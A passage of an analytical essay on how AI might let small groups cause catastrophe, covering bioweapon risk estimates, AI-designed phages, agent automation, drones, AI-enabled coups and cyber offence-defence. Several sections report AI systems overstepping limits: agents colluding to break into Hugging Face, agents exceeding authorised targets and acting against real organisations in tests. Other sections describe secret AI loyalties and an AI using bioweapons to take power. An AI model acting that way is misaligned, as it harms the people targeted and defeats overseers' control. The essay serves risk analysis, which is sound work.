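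Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that all their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They expect the main future danger to come from technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build, which their calculations from historical data leave out. Snyder-Beattie, who now runs a large biosecurity grant programme, has since put the chance of extinction from a biological catastrophe in our lifetimes at 1% to 3%.

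They also argue that uncertainty about a very small risk should make people more worried. Suppose someone is 90% sure that a risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is one in a thousand. The average is then about one in 10,000, a hundred times the original estimate. The arithmetic is correct, but nearly all of the result comes from the one-in-a-thousand figure, which still needs a justification.

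### Thorstad's objection

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks nobody has given a good enough reason for an estimate like Ord's 1 in 30. In *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, Thorstad (2023) looks for supporting arguments in Ord's chapter and finds a list of familiar facts, such as laboratory leaks, the Soviet weapons programme and the falling cost of biotechnology. He accepts most of these facts but doesn't see how they lead to extinction or permanent collapse. The thousand-page official assessment of research on dangerous viruses modelled no more than 80 million deaths.

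Much of the disagreement is about the starting point for estimating the probability. Thorstad points out that most imaginable risks to humanity have probabilities far below one in 10,000, perhaps one in 10 billion or less. On this view, an estimate of one in 30 is an extraordinary claim that needs a detailed argument. Ord starts from the trend in biotechnology. It is improving quickly, a growing number of people can use it, and no known law of nature prevents it from producing a weapon that could end civilisation. From that starting point, a probability of one in 10 billion is hard to justify.

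Thorstad's criticism of Ord's 1 in 30 estimate is convincing. Ord's chapter doesn't support that number over 1 in 3,000, and Ord himself doesn't claim much precision. But some of Thorstad's evidence for a very low risk is weaker than he suggests. He argues that nobody thinks 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 would include an existential catastrophe. Steven Byrnes replied that the worry is about pandemics much deadlier than COVID-19.

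Thorstad also quotes an expert who judged that twenty years of Soviet work had not produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle. This shows that thousands of scientists can struggle to engineer what they want. But a battlefield weapon has to be predictable and spare the side that uses it, and someone who wanted to kill as many people as possible wouldn't need those properties.

Another part of the dispute may be impossible to settle in public. Thorstad says he has struggled to get worried people to tell him what the threat is supposed to be. Snyder-Beattie writes in *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part I* that he knows of many cases where an assumption about the limits of such weapons proved wrong, and that he won't describe them publicly. His silence is responsible, but readers can't check evidence they haven't seen, so it shouldn't change their views much.

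### Mirror life

A year after Thorstad's essay, a group of scientists publicly described a possible danger of the kind he had asked for. Many molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand, and all known life uses the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and in July 2026 *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) still described the idea as strictly hypothetical.

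*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, 2024) called for a halt to work towards creating mirror organisms. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria might escape many of the defences of people, animals and plants. They might also have few natural predators. The paper has 38 authors, including two Nobel laureates and some scientists who had spent years working towards mirror life.

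Isolated communities can hide from an epidemic because it needs people to carry it to them. But Snyder-Beattie describes a worst case in which mirror bacteria live in soil and dust and infect anyone who goes outside unprotected, so even an island that turned away every ship might not be safe. He used to assume that people would need something like spacesuits, but he now thinks existing respirators and good air filters could protect a household even from this.

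A small group working alone is unlikely to create mirror life. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build mirror bacteria in 10 to 30 years, and Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* reports that this would take further breakthroughs and substantial investment. A small group would become a threat mainly after a well-funded laboratory had created the bacteria, because they copy themselves and a thief would need only a sample. AI could shorten the 10 to 30 years, but nobody has measured by how much.

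The warning describes a specific mechanism, which Thorstad had complained nobody would do. It doesn't justify Ord's number, which he published four years earlier. It is also encouraging that the people best placed to create the danger asked everyone to stop at least a decade before they expected it to be possible.

### Is AI raising the ceiling?

Spreading known skills can't cause extinction if no known weapon could cause it. A million people who can each start an epidemic like the 1918 influenza could do appalling damage, but probably none of them could kill everyone. For extinction, AI would first have to make possible a weapon deadlier than any known today, and the ability to make it would then have to reach people who wanted to use it.

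AI has started to do this for viruses that infect bacteria, called bacteriophages or phages. In September 2025, Samuel King, Brian Hie and their colleagues at Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research centre in California, reported using AI models trained on DNA to write complete phage genomes. They used a simple, well-studied phage as their template and tested about 300 of the generated genomes in the laboratory. Sixteen produced working viruses.

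Some of the sixteen outgrew the natural phage in direct competition. A mixture of them also overcame three strains of bacteria that had become resistant to the natural phage. This is promising for medicine, because doctors want to use phages against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. Biologists had altered this phage by hand for decades, but nobody had used AI to write whole working genomes before. The result is evidence that AI can find designs that evolution has not produced.

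This is still a long way from a threat to humans. Phages don't infect people, and the AI models' developers had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. The template's genome is one of the smallest of any virus, at about 5,400 letters, compared with about 30,000 for a coronavirus. Even with such a small genome, about 19 in 20 designs failed.

Testing is an even bigger difference. Researchers can put hundreds of phage designs on dishes of bacteria and soon see which ones work, but no dish can show how well a virus would spread through a city or how many people it would kill. An AI model therefore has to predict spread and deaths from much poorer data, and the attacker can't check its predictions without releasing the virus. The phage researchers were also experts, who chose the template and decided which designs to test.

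The danger thresholds that AI companies set for help with new weapons don't settle the question either, because they concern catastrophes far short of extinction. For example, a model could cross Anthropic's CB-2 threshold without bringing anyone noticeably closer to being able to kill the last few million people.

### Collapse without extinction

Civilisation could end even if no weapon could kill everyone. Vermeer's team deliberately left this possibility out and considered only human extinction. Their work is good evidence that a small group couldn't cause extinction with today's tools, but it provides almost no evidence about whether one could end civilisation.

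ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe two scenarios from work by Gopal and colleagues, including the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. In the "wildfire" scenario, a disease spreads so fast and kills so many people that the workers who provide food, water, power and policing fall ill or refuse to go to work. In the "stealth" scenario, most of humanity catches a disease before anyone notices it. RAND has also studied a fast and a silent scenario, and thinks that severe attacks may come close to the worst plagues in history.

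In the wildfire scenario, the disease would not have to kill most people itself, because shortages could kill people who never caught it. If too many workers stayed at home, food deliveries and power could fail. Cities hold only a few days' food, and many would soon have no clean water without power. Nobody knows how deadly a disease would have to be to keep that many workers at home. Nearly all essential services continued during COVID-19, which killed fewer than one in a hundred of those infected.

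AI could make this kind of collapse more likely just by spreading existing skills. In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt (2022) argued that releasing many pandemic viruses at the same time could threaten the stability of civilisation. He expected that within a decade, tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information needed to start a pandemic on their own. Righetti estimates that a similar number, 89,000, could already make a virus. The two differ more on whether those people would have a working design. Righetti gives only a 40% chance that any known design could cause an epidemic, while Esvelt's argument requires several that work.

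The Black Death is the best evidence against permanent collapse. Thorstad cites Ord's observation that it killed between a quarter and a half of the people in the regions it struck, and that European civilisation faltered but recovered. Modern societies are richer and understand germs, but they also depend much more on people far away. Most medieval Europeans lived on or near the land that fed them, while a city of ten million people has to bring in food from far away.

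Civilisation could collapse and later recover. If 90% of people died, about as many would remain as were alive when the Industrial Revolution began, and they would have libraries, tools and millions of trained people. But much of the coal, oil and metal that was easy to extract would already be gone. It seems more likely than not that the survivors would rebuild, but civilisation has never had to recover from a global collapse, so it would be hard to defend a specific probability, whether 60% or 95%.

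Snyder-Beattie has come to think that even exotic biological threats are unlikely to cause extinction directly, and that most of the existential risk is indirect. The indirect routes he considers include collapse and an AI system that uses biological weapons to help it take power. He is right that these routes are harder to rule out, but they are also harder to estimate, because they depend on how societies behave in conditions nobody has seen.

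### Who would want everyone dead?

People who want everyone to die are only part of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The philosopher Émile Torres, who has studied them in most detail, calls them omnicidal agents. Torres's 2018 paper *Who would destroy the world?* describes people who might willingly press a button that killed everyone, including believers in a religious apocalypse, environmental extremists who see humanity as a disease, people who think only extinction can end suffering, and individuals with a grudge against the whole world.

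Some people have wanted human extinction, but so far they have had little ability to cause it. Eric Harris, one of the two teenagers who carried out the Columbine school shooting in 1999, wrote in his journal that nobody should survive. Millett and Snyder-Beattie quote the Gaia Liberation Front, an obscure environmental group that called for human extinction to save the planet but is not known to have attacked anyone.

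The more organised groups have usually planned to survive. In 1972, R.I.S.E., a small group founded by two students in Chicago, wanted to kill most of humanity with germs and start again with a few chosen people. The plot ended when recruits went to the police. Ord says that Aum Shinrikyo wanted human extinction, as do Millett and Snyder-Beattie, but Thorstad says research on the cult clearly shows this is false. Thorstad has the better case, because the cult's leader, Asahara, taught that his followers would live through the coming war. A cult with that belief might still kill millions of people, but it would have a strong reason not to kill everyone.

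Omnicidal groups are rare partly because someone who wants everyone dead has to recruit people who will accept their own deaths and those of their families, and keep them loyal for years. Any one of them can end the plan by reporting it to the police. Someone acting alone avoids this problem but can't do the work of an organisation.

A small group could cause civilisation to collapse without intending to. Vermeer argues that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, but an epidemic can spread much further than the people who started it intended. The potential attackers therefore include anyone willing to release something that spreads by itself, even if they only want to punish one country or misjudge how far it will travel. There are surely more of these people than people who want humanity to end.

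Leaving aside AI systems that act for themselves, Snyder-Beattie attributes about 80% of the risk of a catastrophe that kills a substantial fraction of humanity to terrorists and other non-state attackers, 15% to states and 5% to accidents by well-meaning scientists. He warns against taking the numbers too literally, and they assume a future in which technology, probably with a lot of help from AI, has made weapons this destructive much easier to get. Sandberg and Nelson's model suggests that as long as an attack takes many difficult steps, a powerful actor is more likely to be behind it.

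## What changes when AI is more general and works on its own?

A long chain of difficult steps protects against weak attackers only while they lack the skills for most of the steps. AI could weaken this protection. A more general system can help with every step instead of one or two, and a more autonomous one can carry out a step itself, so less depends on whether the attacker can follow its advice.

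### Help with every step

Suppose that an attack takes five steps, all of which have to succeed, and that an attacker has a 20% chance at each. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The table shows what happens if AI raises the chance to 80% at some of the steps:

| Steps AI helps with | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03% |
| 1 | 0.13% |
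| 2 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 2% |
| 4 | 8% |
| 5 | 33% |

Help with each extra step multiplies the chance of success by four, so help with all five multiplies it by about 1,000. But most of the increase in percentage points comes from help with the last step, which adds 25 points, compared with a tenth of a point for the first. If models gradually learned to help with more steps, a test of the whole task would show almost no successes for a long time and then many.

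Many of the experts Righetti interviewed described the barriers to a biological attack as slices of Swiss cheese, each of which stops some attempts and lets others through. They said that no single technical step blocks every attempt today, and that removing one would not make success certain. For this reason, Righetti's AI scenarios combine several kinds of help.

Treating the steps as independent exaggerates what general AI would add. If the same fifth of attackers succeeded at every step and everyone else failed at every step, 20% would complete the attack without AI. Help with one step would add nothing, and help with all five would raise the success rate only fourfold, to 80%. Real attackers are probably somewhere between this case and full independence. In the Active Site trial, success at the hard tasks seemed concentrated in a few able people.

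One step may also stay hard however good the advice is. If AI raises the chance of success to 80% on four steps but the attacker has only a 1% chance at the fifth, the attack succeeds about 0.4% of the time, compared with 33% if all five steps were at 80%. That is still 256 times the success rate without AI, which is about once in 60,000 attempts. A hard step can therefore keep successful attacks rare even though AI has made them much more likely. AI's help with the other steps makes no difference only if nobody can do the hard one.

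Attackers may get more than one try at each step. If an attack has five steps and each try has a 20% chance of working, five tries per step raise the chance of passing a given step to 67%, and the chance of completing all five from 0.03% to 14%, without any improvement in skill. AI agents let attackers make extra tries with little effort when the work is done at a computer and the result is easy to check, as in much of hacking, but they can't speed up lab work that has to wait for cells to grow.

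In biology, researchers disagree about which step, if any, will stay hard. Jia and colleagues consider inexperience in the laboratory a weak barrier, while Rodriguez and colleagues still think hands-on skill matters a great deal.

Thinking of a new threat may be another hard step. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI asked two leading pandemic scientists to pose as attackers without specialist knowledge and look for dangerous ideas using a version of the model without safeguards. Turner quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. The scientists deliberately used short, open-ended prompts, so this is weak evidence of what an expert could get from the model with more effort.

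### Using and rebuilding specialised tools

Biological design tools mostly help people who already have training, but a general-purpose agent could operate such a tool for someone who doesn't understand it. In a study for RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues tested seven agents and found that they could begin to do this (*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, 2026). The study covered only the first stages of using the tools, and Lee and colleagues recommend separate tests of whether agents can design anything with them.

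AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) explains that some developers publish only part of the information about their tools, either to protect the tools' commercial value or to prevent misuse. That protection fails if an agent can make a working copy from what the developer did publish.

In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in October with tools of varying complexity. Leading coding agents, including some based on open-weight models, rebuilt some of the tools well but had limited success with a highly complex one. The researchers advise developers to be more careful about what they publish.

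The result may overstate the danger. There was moderate evidence that some agents had memorized parts of the publicly available tools during training. They could not have memorized tools that developers kept secret, which are the ones that restricted access is meant to protect. The agents also received training data and computing time, which an actor with few resources would have to find. Even with a working design tool, that actor would need to complete other steps to produce a weapon.

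### Agents in place of staff

Ordinary software projects provide the best evidence of how much time and human supervision agents need, because their owners have no reason to hide it. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the programmer Jarred Sumner describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days.

GitHub, which hosts software projects, rebuilt the program that runs its coding agent in about three and a half months. The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work with a team's support, and put the AI bill at about $120,000. The engineer thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

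Ten engineers at $200,000 a year each would cost $2 million to $4 million over one to two years. The AI bill and one engineer's pay for three and a half months come to less than $200,000, so the saving is at least tenfold if we ignore the team's support. In Righetti's classification of attackers, work that needed the budget of an organised group would now fit the budget of an individual. Research can be cheap too, as when Anthropic spent about $100,000 on AI use to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard.

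These software projects suited agents unusually well because programmers who rewrite an existing program can run the old and new versions side by side and see where they differ. People developing a new weapon have no such test. The cell in Yemen that had Claude write its rocket software learned that something was wrong only when the test flight apparently failed.

AI agents replace labour more completely than they replace expertise, because someone still has to judge their work. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes eight scientific projects in which agents updated old programs. The agents couldn't judge whether the science was right, so much of the human work moved from writing code to verifying the results. An untrained attacker would also be unable to judge whether an agent's scientific work was right.

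The number of people a project still needs depends on how much of the work agents can do:

people still needed = people needed before × share of the work that agents can't do

If agents could do 90% of the work of a 20-person hacking project, two people would be enough. If they could do only 30% of the work of a 20-person weapons laboratory, the laboratory would still need 14 people. This arithmetic works only if each person can do any of the remaining work. In practice, a laboratory may need both a chemist and an engineer, even if neither has enough work to fill their time.

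A smaller group is also easier to keep secret, because fewer people can go to the police. But if the group uses an agent that runs on an AI company's computers, the company can see what the group asks for. Anthropic learned of the Yemeni cell this way. A group can avoid this by running an open-weight model on its own machines, but then it has to obtain and maintain them.

Agents could also solve some of the management problems that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found in secret weapons programmes. Copies of a model can share everything they find without making a leak more likely. But agents may not report failures honestly, because chatbots often tell users what they want to hear.

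| Limit on a small group | Effect of capable agents |
|---|---|
| Headcount | Falls a lot for computer work and much less for physical work |
| Expertise | Agents supply much of it, but someone still has to notice serious mistakes |
| Trust | Fewer members can betray the plan, but an AI company may see it |
| Money | The group pays fewer people, but it has to pay for AI |
| Materials and equipment | Little change |
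| Physical work | Little change without robots |
| Computing power | Becomes a new limit, especially for a group that runs its own models |

### Laboratory work

Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) reports that AI has advanced more slowly in biology than in mathematics or physics because biologists have to do physical experiments. It says GPT-5 was the first version of the model to show it could do new laboratory work, in tests that OpenAI set up with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. In other experiments, a liquid-handling robot assembled DNA correctly by following instructions that an older OpenAI model had written.

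Turning a digital design into physical DNA could be a bottleneck for attackers. In RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026), Brady, Lee and colleagues studied this step by giving agents based on eight models a simulated benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes short pieces of DNA. The agents had to design DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein and for part of an influenza virus.

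The older models kept making one small mistake that would have ruined the result. The three newest models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro) reliably produced designs that passed every check, including expert review. Brady and colleagues also had one of the harmless designs made. It came from an agent using the older model o3, and its laboratory instructions needed only minor changes. The bacteria that received the DNA glowed green under ultraviolet light, as intended.

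Four of the models refused every request that involved influenza, according to *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary of the study. Two of them also refused about half the requests for the harmless protein. Brady and colleagues warn against treating the refusals as effective protection, because they did not seriously try to get around them.

The study is good evidence that agents can do the design work for this step. It is much weaker evidence about what attackers could do, because it covered only one assembly method and one step of many. Someone also had to buy the machine, supply it and handle the DNA that came out.

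In a newer test that covers a whole project, Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory and check the results. This would take weeks in a real laboratory. Turner quotes OpenAI as saying that the model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data with no human guidance after the start. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

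The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which few people with limited resources have. A group could instead pay a commercial laboratory to run its experiments, but the laboratory's staff could then see what the group had ordered. For now, automation mostly helps people who already have a good laboratory. This would change if general-purpose robots became cheap enough and could do the work in an ordinary room, because a small group could then do without both a scientist and a technician.

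### Armed drones

Drones already do physical work that used to require human fighters. In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack air bases thousands of kilometres apart. Ukraine put the damage at about $7 billion. American officials thought the drones had destroyed around ten aircraft, far fewer than Ukraine claimed, but even that damage would far exceed the cost of the drones.

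The operation took many people. A state intelligence service spent about a year and a half preparing it, and President Zelensky said that each of the 117 drones had its own pilot. Drones that could find and attack targets by themselves would not need pilots, but people would still have to buy them, arm them and get them into position.

If each drone killed one person on average, a catastrophe would take tens of thousands of drones. At $1,000 each, they would cost tens of millions of dollars, roughly what Aum spent on its weapons. Money might therefore not be the obstacle, but no terrorist group has ever prepared anything on that scale in secret. Drones seem much more likely to help small groups kill hundreds of people than tens of thousands, unless the attack also disabled something that many more people depend on.

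Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) reports that analysts consider the jihadist movement too fragmented to repeat an operation as sophisticated as September 11. However, experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said there was a significant gap between the threat from drones and the response to it.

### Few people, but not weak ones

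AI could also let a small group seize control of a country, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* (2025). They consider AI systems that surpass the best human experts at the skills most useful for seizing power, such as developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. With such systems, a few people or even one person might no longer need soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey.

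"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power. The leaders of an institution could make its AI workforce loyal only to themselves. Someone could give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Or a few people could have sole access to the AI abilities that a coup requires. The paper argues that even established democracies would be at risk.

The plotters of an AI-enabled coup might be very few, but they would have substantial resources. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think the most likely plotters are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who already control computing power, armed forces or a government. An outsider with access to the same AI model would not command an army or hold a position that people were used to obeying.

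Secret loyalties come closest to being something a group with few resources could use, because a few employees might be able to plant one in their company's AI system without their managers knowing. They would still be using their employer's money and computers, and the plan would work only if a government or an army later relied on the system. Outsiders would first have to get people into the company or break into its computers.

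A coup may kill few people, but a failed one can lead to a catastrophe. The Spanish Civil War, which killed hundreds of thousands of people, began with a coup that only partly succeeded. Anyone who used AI systems to take power would also have to trust them with weapons, and might lose that power if the systems had goals of their own.

### What the human still contributes

If an AI agent could plan and carry out a whole attack, someone would still have to set its goal, start it and pay for it. But lack of ability would no longer stop most people who want to cause a catastrophe, because nearly everyone with access to such an agent would be able to cause one. The risk would then depend mainly on how many people with access wanted to use it for an attack, and on whether anyone stopped them.

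Agents would also remove the need for patience if they did all the work. Righetti estimates that 8% of people who put in the first month of a year-long project would see it through. With agents, almost all of them could, and that alone would mean about 12 times as many projects lasting the full year. The need for patience would still provide much of its protection against biological attacks for as long as a person had to do the laboratory work, but its protection against hacking could disappear sooner.

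In April 2023, soon after the first popular software for running chatbots as agents appeared, an anonymous user told an agent to destroy humanity, named it ChaosGPT and posted the results online. The agent searched the web for powerful weapons, wrote some hostile messages on Twitter and achieved nothing else. The user may have been joking, but the episode suggests that people will try this whenever new agents become available. The main protection in 2023 was that the agent was not capable enough to succeed.

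### Releasing something nobody can control

A group can release a system without being able to control it. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a worm that copied itself much faster than he had intended. It slowed or disabled perhaps 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris wasn't trying to do damage, and once the worm was out he couldn't stop it.

An AI agent that nobody controlled would need computing power to keep running. It would multiply only if each copy obtained enough computing power to run more than one new copy before someone shut it down. This is difficult for large models. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) takes up about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, around 60 times as much as an ordinary home computer has. The copies would therefore need expensive servers, whose owners would probably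 notice that someone else was using them. A smaller model could run on far more machines but would be less capable.

Many agents working together can achieve more than one agent. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately began to communicate, and about 700 of them helped break into Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI was paying for all the computing power they used, but a small group would have to buy or steal its own.

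Some agents would refuse to take part in an attack. At least one agent in the July incident declined because it judged the activity malicious. Companies can also train agents to stay within their instructions. OpenAI built a test based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But the test measures whether agents exceed their instructions, so it doesn't show whether they would refuse an attacker whose instructions are harmful from the start.

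Refusals of harmful instructions can be unreliable. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that an early version of the model rarely refused one set of harmful biology requests when OpenAI had turned off the separate filters around it. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them. The versions with full safeguards refused them throughout. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same requests on different days. Refusals also don't protect against a group that has an open-weight model without safeguards.

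Agents that don't refuse may still fail. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes has a 37% chance of completing 100 actions without an error and almost no chance of completing 1,000. Agents do much better when they can see what went wrong, as they often can in programming. In a plan that relies on people's reactions or slow experiments, an agent may not notice a mistake until much of the later work depends on it.

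Uncontrolled agents can also attract attention quickly. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test on 28 July in which agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

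An hour was enough because AISI controlled the computers running the agents. If a hostile group released similar agents from its own servers, the victims would have to notice the attack, trace it and persuade someone to disconnect the machines. That could take days, or longer if the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere.

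## Do defenders with the same tools cancel the advantage?

A company under attack can use AI too, and can usually afford more of it than the attacker. Governments and large companies have more money and computing power than any small group, and AI developers can give them a new model months before releasing it to the public. If AI makes all security spending more effective, the organisations that spend the most should benefit the most.

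The usual reply is that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders have to protect every target. If 10,000 organisations share $100 million of extra security spending equally, each gets $10,000, but a group with $100,000 can spend all of it on attacking one of them. Even if defenders make 99.9% of those organisations impossible to break into, ten are still vulnerable.

For hacking, this reply is weaker than it sounds. Breaking into ten organisations would not be a catastrophe unless millions of people depended on them. Defenders whose systems run the same software also don't have to divide their money, because one fix protects all of those systems. The reply is stronger for biology, where one release can start an epidemic. Even there, the attacker has to complete every step of the project, so defenders can stop it by blocking any one of them.

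Some people doubt that technology does much to change whether attackers or defenders have the easier job (the offence-defence balance). The writer Maxwell Tabarrok points out that deaths in conflict show no clear long-run trend. In a reply, *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, Cullen O'Keefe objects that these deaths don't measure the balance. Most of them also came from wars involving states, so they are poor evidence about small groups.

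### When both sides get better tools

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. In their simple model of hacking, each side searches the same software for flaws, and each unit of effort finds one. The defender fixes every flaw it finds, so the attacker can use only those the defender missed:

usable flaws = flaws the attacker finds × share of all flaws the defender misses

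The table applies the formula to software with ten flaws. The third column assumes that each side finds exactly the stated number, at random.

| Flaws the defender finds | Average usable flaws if the attacker finds as many | Chance that the attacker has at least one | Average usable flaws if the attacker finds a quarter as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 98% | 0.4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 99.6% | 0.6 |
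| 8 | 1.6 | 98% | 0.4 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

When attackers and defenders both do more searching for flaws, the attacker benefits at first, because the two sides mostly find different ones. With still more searching, the defender benefits, because it has found nearly all of them. A defender with four times the attacker's resources is safer at every level of searching, but its risk still rises before it falls.

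The average can make the defender look safer than it is. If an attack needs only one flaw, an equally matched attacker still has a 98% chance of having one after the defender has fixed eight out of ten. In this model, most of the defender's gain comes from fixing the last few flaws.

Defenders may never finish finding flaws, because programmers keep adding more with new code. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated searching to favour defenders decisively only if it finds most of the flaws faster than new ones appear. They also show that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws. Attackers and defenders seem likely to do so if they use similar AI models.

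The pattern doesn't hold for every kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe think that adding missiles on both sides would keep favouring the attacker, because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. They leave attacks with pathogens to future work, but their reasoning suggests asking whether defenders can block every route of attack. A vaccine usually protects against one disease or a few related ones, so an attacker could choose a different disease. Indoor air-cleaning systems and good respirators work against almost anything that spreads through the air, but only where people have already installed or bought them.

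### Fixing software

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could secure their software before similar models spread. In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that the project found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

Anthropic also reports that the head start had ended by September. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could also write working attacks by itself and had no meaningful safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in saying this, but a separate comparison by Epoch AI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking.

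The count of 10,000 flaws is hard to interpret without knowing how many remain. If there were 11,000 in total, attackers would have few left to use, but if there were a million, finding 10,000 would barely affect them.

A fix also protects nobody until it reaches users, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could build attacks on the Firefox browser from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model produced working attacks on all six versions released between mid-September and late October, for about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours for each attack, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

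The low price leaves out most of what the experiment cost. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic setup. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome browser without success. Mozilla and Google now update their browsers every week, which may still be too slow. The researchers don't say whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

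Attackers may already be trying to use AI to turn security patches into exploits. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reports that Google found an AI system designed to do this. An attacker may not need the published patch. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw when given only a rough idea of what it was about.

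Defenders therefore have to install fixes faster, which leaves less time to test them. A faulty CrowdStrike update disabled millions of computers in July 2024 without any attacker, and rushed fixes could cause more such failures. Weekly updates are also much easier for a browser than for a power station, which may have to stop equipment to install them.

### Protecting people from disease

Protection against a new disease takes far longer to reach people than a software fix. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain and the United States authorised their first vaccines in December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the time in between, and AI can't speed those up as much as design.

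Several governments want to be able to produce a vaccine within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If cases doubled every five days, one case would still become about a million in that time. Early warning, protective equipment and changes in behaviour would have to slow the disease until the vaccine arrived.

In Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina argues that AI can help scientists understand a new virus and develop vaccines and treatments sooner. She also notes that an attacker would still have to do physical laboratory work, but so would the people making the vaccine.

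Britain is trying to speed up defences against biological threats. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a non-profit in October with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. It will first work on detecting new threats earlier and developing vaccines and treatments faster.

The companies' share, two thirds of the headline £300 million, consists of computing power, credits for using their models, special access and technical support. These should help researchers with the parts of the work that AI can already speed up most, but the lab can't use them to buy respirators or build a vaccine factory.

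Some defences will take years to build. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) describes a RAND report that proposes nine overlapping ways to stop a biological attack before anyone releases a pathogen. RAND considered only attacks at least about ten times as bad as COVID-19. The hardest of the nine would take more than four years.

### How long do defenders have?

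Defenders have the most control over a dangerous ability while only closed models have it. A company can monitor a closed model, improve its safeguards or withdraw it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers lose these options permanently when they release a model's weights, because people can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it privately.

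Open-weight models now catch up with public closed models within months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models in overall ability. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap in hacking seems to be longer. In October, Epoch AI put it at six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). AISI found a gap of four to seven months for open-weight models released earlier in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

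These estimates depend on which tests are used. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones, possibly because developers trained their models on material from the public tests. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Those models would give defenders extra time only if the companies shared them.

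A small group may have to wait longer, because the best open-weight models need expensive servers. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

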